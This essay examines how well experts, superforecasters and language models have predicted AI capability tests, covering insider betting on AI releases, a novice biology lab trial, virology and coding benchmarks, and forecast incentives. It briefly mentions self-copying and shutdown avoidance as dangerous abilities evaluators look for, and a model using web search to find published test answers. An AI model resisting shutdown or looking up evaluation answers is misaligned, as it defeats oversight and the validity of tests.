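People with inside information have already bet on AI companies. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's bets. The data firm Unusual Whales separately flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on events including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

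Suspicious timing does not prove that a trader had inside information. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, but the traders may have relied on public rumours or luck.

In the best-documented case, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, in May 2026 with using confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket bets about search trends (Associated Press, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, 2026). The same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to the blog post *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*.

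None of these cases involved a dangerous-capability evaluation, but people can already bet on AI models' test scores. Struct's *google gemini parlay* lists a Polymarket contract that required Gemini 3 to score at least 40% on two difficult benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, and a Google model to lead a popular ranking. The contract attracted 536 traders.

Prediction markets have begun to restrict insiders. Polymarket now bars people from trading if they may hold confidential information or could influence the event. Its rival Kalshi fined three political candidates for betting on their own races and banned them for five years, according to CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data Into a $1.2M Polymarket*. Employers have been slower to respond. Semafor contacted more than 100 organisations in early 2026 and found that few had explicit rules, although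 OpenAI had banned such bets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026).

US law may also deter insiders. On October 26, 2026, a federal court let prosecutors proceed with their case against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the court ruled that commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, but left for trial whether the bets were "swaps", a type of contract the law regulates.

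Organisers should make experts declare their financial interests and sign a ban on outside bets, rather than rely on the courts or the markets' own rules. Experts who break the ban should lose all their forecast payments. The ban should last from an expert's first briefing until the result is public, and it should cover bets on release dates as well as test scores, because a model that reaches the threshold may be released late. Polymarket's public ledger makes trades traceable but does not show traders' names, so some violations will go unnoticed. Organisers should therefore also limit how many people see confidential details of the test.

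## How accurate expert forecasts of capability tests have been

In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters overestimated how much AI models would help novices in a biology laboratory and expected models to take longer than they did to match virologists on a written test. Forecasts of software and mathematics benchmark results have been more accurate, though partly by luck.

### A forecast of a laboratory trial

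In August 2025, near the end of its laboratory trial with 153 novices but before the results were in, the nonprofit Active Site asked the institute to collect forecasts. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Respondents predicted what percentage of the novices with access to AI, and of those without it, would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

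| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Only five of 76 novices succeeded without AI and four of 77 with it, so chance could explain some of the error. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, as forecast, five or fewer would succeed in about 9% of trials, so that forecast may have been reasonable. But if the true rate with AI were 27%, four or fewer would succeed in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in only 0.3% of trials.

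The trial's designers were further off than the median forecaster. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices found assembling DNA and producing the virus much harder than the designers expected, and growing cells easier, even though the designers had consulted experts and run pilot tests. This misjudgment left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the internet group's actual success rate.

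Forecasters may also have underestimated how hard it is to succeed at three tasks in a row. If each task has an independent 65% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all three is 27%. According to Active Site, 69% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, but only 16% at assembling DNA and 18% at producing the virus. Parry and colleagues report group medians only for the three tasks together, so we can't tell which task the forecasters misjudged most.

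The trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors (METR, 2026), who describes the recorded predictions as a very useful reference point.

### Superforecasters and virologists

The superforecasters' median forecasts were closest to the results, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. But none of the group comparisons that Parry and colleagues report is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The closest to significance was on the success rate with AI, where the virologists' median was 40% and everyone else's was 20% (p = 0.065). On the same question, comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave p = 0.239.

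Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample at random many times to see how much the groups' order depended on who happened to take part. The order stayed the same in more than 75% of the redraws. This is modest support for the order, since it could have changed in almost a quarter of them.

The forecasters' scores on 12 questions with known answers give somewhat stronger evidence. The researchers used a scoring rule for quantile forecasts to identify the most accurate fifth of the sample, which contained 10 superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the researchers acknowledge that the top-fifth cutoff was arbitrary, and they had tried others.

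The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate the novices. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would nearly double it. Both ratios fall within the 95% confidence interval for the actual ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. When the trial's researchers later pooled evidence from all five tasks, they estimated the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32, with a similarly wide range. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed about uplift, but a developer who cared mainly about uplift would have had little reason to ignore the virologists.

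### How the result changed estimates of risk

The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. To count, the outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

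Forecasters' accuracy about how novices would perform in the laboratory trial had little connection with their views on risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters initially gave a median risk estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. That difference is small relative to the spread in the whole sample, where the middle half of estimates ranged 200-fold, from 0.005% to 1%.

Forecasters also said how a future trial's results would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded at the core tasks, it would rise to 1.3%. A developer could use such answers to choose a threshold before the next trial, when nobody has a result to defend.

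The median forecast for the group with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%, a gap of about one person in a group of 77. This close agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because the forecasters had seen both the first result and each other's predictions. They may all have started from 5.2% and added a little.

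### A virology test that models passed early

In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It asked when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists. The median answer was after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

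Models have since scored well above humans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives one model's accuracy on the test as 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts on the text-only questions. That model tied for third place among 13 models.

The early result also provides a rough check on conditional forecasts. The median expert in this study put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team. A model then matched it. Yet later in 2025, the median forecaster in the survey about the laboratory trial again put the risk at 0.3%, even though that question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different samples, so this doesn't show that anyone failed to follow their own forecast. Still, organisers can't assume that experts will raise their estimates as much as their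 conditional forecasts imply.

The two surveys' estimates were closer for success in the laboratory. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, while the later survey's figure was 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded at the core tasks. The experts in the earlier survey also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. With protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, their median estimate fell back to 0.4%.

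### Benchmark scores in 2025

Forecasts of several other benchmarks were more accurate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores AI models would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the results.

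| Benchmark | Subject | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Some forecasters judged the tasks to be hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others were predicting what companies would report as well as what models could do, and they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

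The organisers also told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the median forecast had been the same 27 points above the correct figure, it would have been 72%, and the error would have halved. Organisers should therefore check the background figures they provide as carefully as they check the questions.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, which was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards overestimated the result. The combined median was close to the actual 40.7% because it mixed the two groups, and it might have missed by much more if the survey had closed a month earlier.

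Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did contain it, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is encouraging, but five results are too few to test calibration properly, because when scores on a benchmark rise unexpectedly fast, many people's ranges miss the result at once.

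The median survey respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025. Epoch AI recorded the answer as yes, although in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the rating system the month before. Under the quadratic rule, a 30% forecast scores −0.98 if the answer is yes, −0.18 if it is no, and nothing if the organisers cancel the question. A protocol should specify beforehand what happens to a question if a company rewrites its thresholds.

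### Why the errors run in both directions

Benchmarks usually test a model on its own, while Active Site's trial tested what inexperienced people could do with a model's help. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR. The novices in the trial had to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and then carry out the advice by hand, so the benchmark result did not establish that such a model could guide them through an experiment.

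The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. About 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI helped novices far more with tasks on a computer, which involve no manual work, than with laboratory tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to models made novices about four times as accurate. Active Site's researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical laboratory task by only 1.42, and they could not rule out that it made no difference. A forecaster who knew only the first figure would have overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

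Forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in trials unrelated to AI. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, although they were quite good at predicting which would be larger. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, 280 experts were generally too optimistic about a trial of communications technology meant to make politicians more responsive.

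The opposite error on the virology test may have more to do with how far ahead forecasters had to look. They had to predict several years of model progress, whereas the laboratory trial used existing models. If someone had asked them in 2025 how well novices would perform in a laboratory in 2030, their forecasts might have been too low.

The pattern is also less regular than the two biology surveys suggest, since forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Organisers therefore should not automatically lower forecasts of human trials and raise forecasts of benchmarks. They can instead give forecasters recent scores, the rate of improvement, and results from earlier trials with similar participants. Active Site's trial now provides a starting point for forecasting human trials, which earlier forecasters lacked.

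### Forecasts of what a result would mean

Experts may predict a test's results accurately and still disagree about the implications. METR and the institute studied this in a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

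The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. A high score on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would not have changed either group's view much, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

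The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling in a single year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This gap did not close when the forecasts assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times faster. The survey had only 18 participants, so another sample could easily have given different medians. It also cannot show which group is more accurate, since the questions concern events up to 2029 and results that may never occur.

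In a longer project in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute measured how much an evaluation might reduce such disagreements. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

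Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would take a real demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced no such finding. Yet for a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. A developer should therefore not count on one evaluation to settle an argument about how dangerous AI is, even when both sides agree beforehand that the test is relevant.

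### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also predict test results, and in one comparison they were more accurate than human researchers. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 2,290 published benchmark results for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They wrote a description of each test that left out its name and results, then asked several models to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, each made 20 predictions from the same descriptions.

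| Forecaster | Average error | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time (the average result) | 21.7 points | – |
| Seven researchers | 19.6 points | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 points | 0.69 |

The researchers' small advantage over a constant guess slightly understates their skill, because nobody would know the average result beforehand. But they were clearly less accurate than GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. GPT-5 was less accurate on 63 results from safety benchmarks, with an average error of 15.8 points. In the 40-task test, an error of that size would be about six tasks, enough to put a forecast of 25 solved tasks on the wrong side of the threshold. Organisers would also need probabilities from the model, as they do from experts, but Park and colleagues asked it only for a single number and a level of confidence.

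Organisers who use a language model this way have to stop it from looking up the answer. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, it often found the papers that contained the results, and a check showed that it could have identified about 70% of them, so they switched to a restricted search tool. They also tested GPT-5 on 79 results from papers too new for search engines to have indexed. Its average error on these with web search was 14.0 points, so its accuracy did not depend on having seen the answers.

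Some AI systems now perform about as well as superforecasters on general questions about world events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that equalled them on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark. Dominus (2026) objects in *The copier line* that forecasters receive the current prediction market price for some of the questions. By August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough results had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. An AI system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market, which it couldn't do for an unpublished capability test.

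Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters with AI. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the approach suits a small expert panel. The organisers could record a language model's forecast separately and see whether the experts improve on it. They should hide the model's forecast until the experts have submitted theirs, so that the comparison is fair.

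### Whether payment improved the forecasts

None of these exercises compared different ways of paying forecasters. Parry and colleagues do not mention payment for accuracy, and neither does the institute in its summary of the survey about the virology test. Epoch AI mentions a leaderboard for the 2025 benchmark forecasts but no payments. A leaderboard can encourage misreporting in the same way as a prize for the best score.

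The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger tournament that did reward accurate forecasts, along with persuasive arguments. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

Superforecasters appeared to do better on the laboratory trial, but this doesn't show that incentives helped the experts keep up in the tournament. The tournament had different participants, covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and had no unpaid group for comparison. The reciprocal-scoring experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues did have an unpaid group, but it did not involve tests of AI capabilities.

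A single survey of 77 people would probably be too small to measure the effect of payment. Parry and colleagues could not statistically separate a median of 16% from one of 40%, and payment is unlikely to make a bigger difference than that. Organisers could learn more by keeping the same panel for many tests and choosing at random which questions carry a bonus. They could then compare each expert's paid and unpaid forecasts, although experts might neglect the unpaid questions and make the bonus look more effective than it is. METR proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year, which would supply too few final results for this experiment, so most of the questions would have to come from benchmarks and intermediate observations during the trials.
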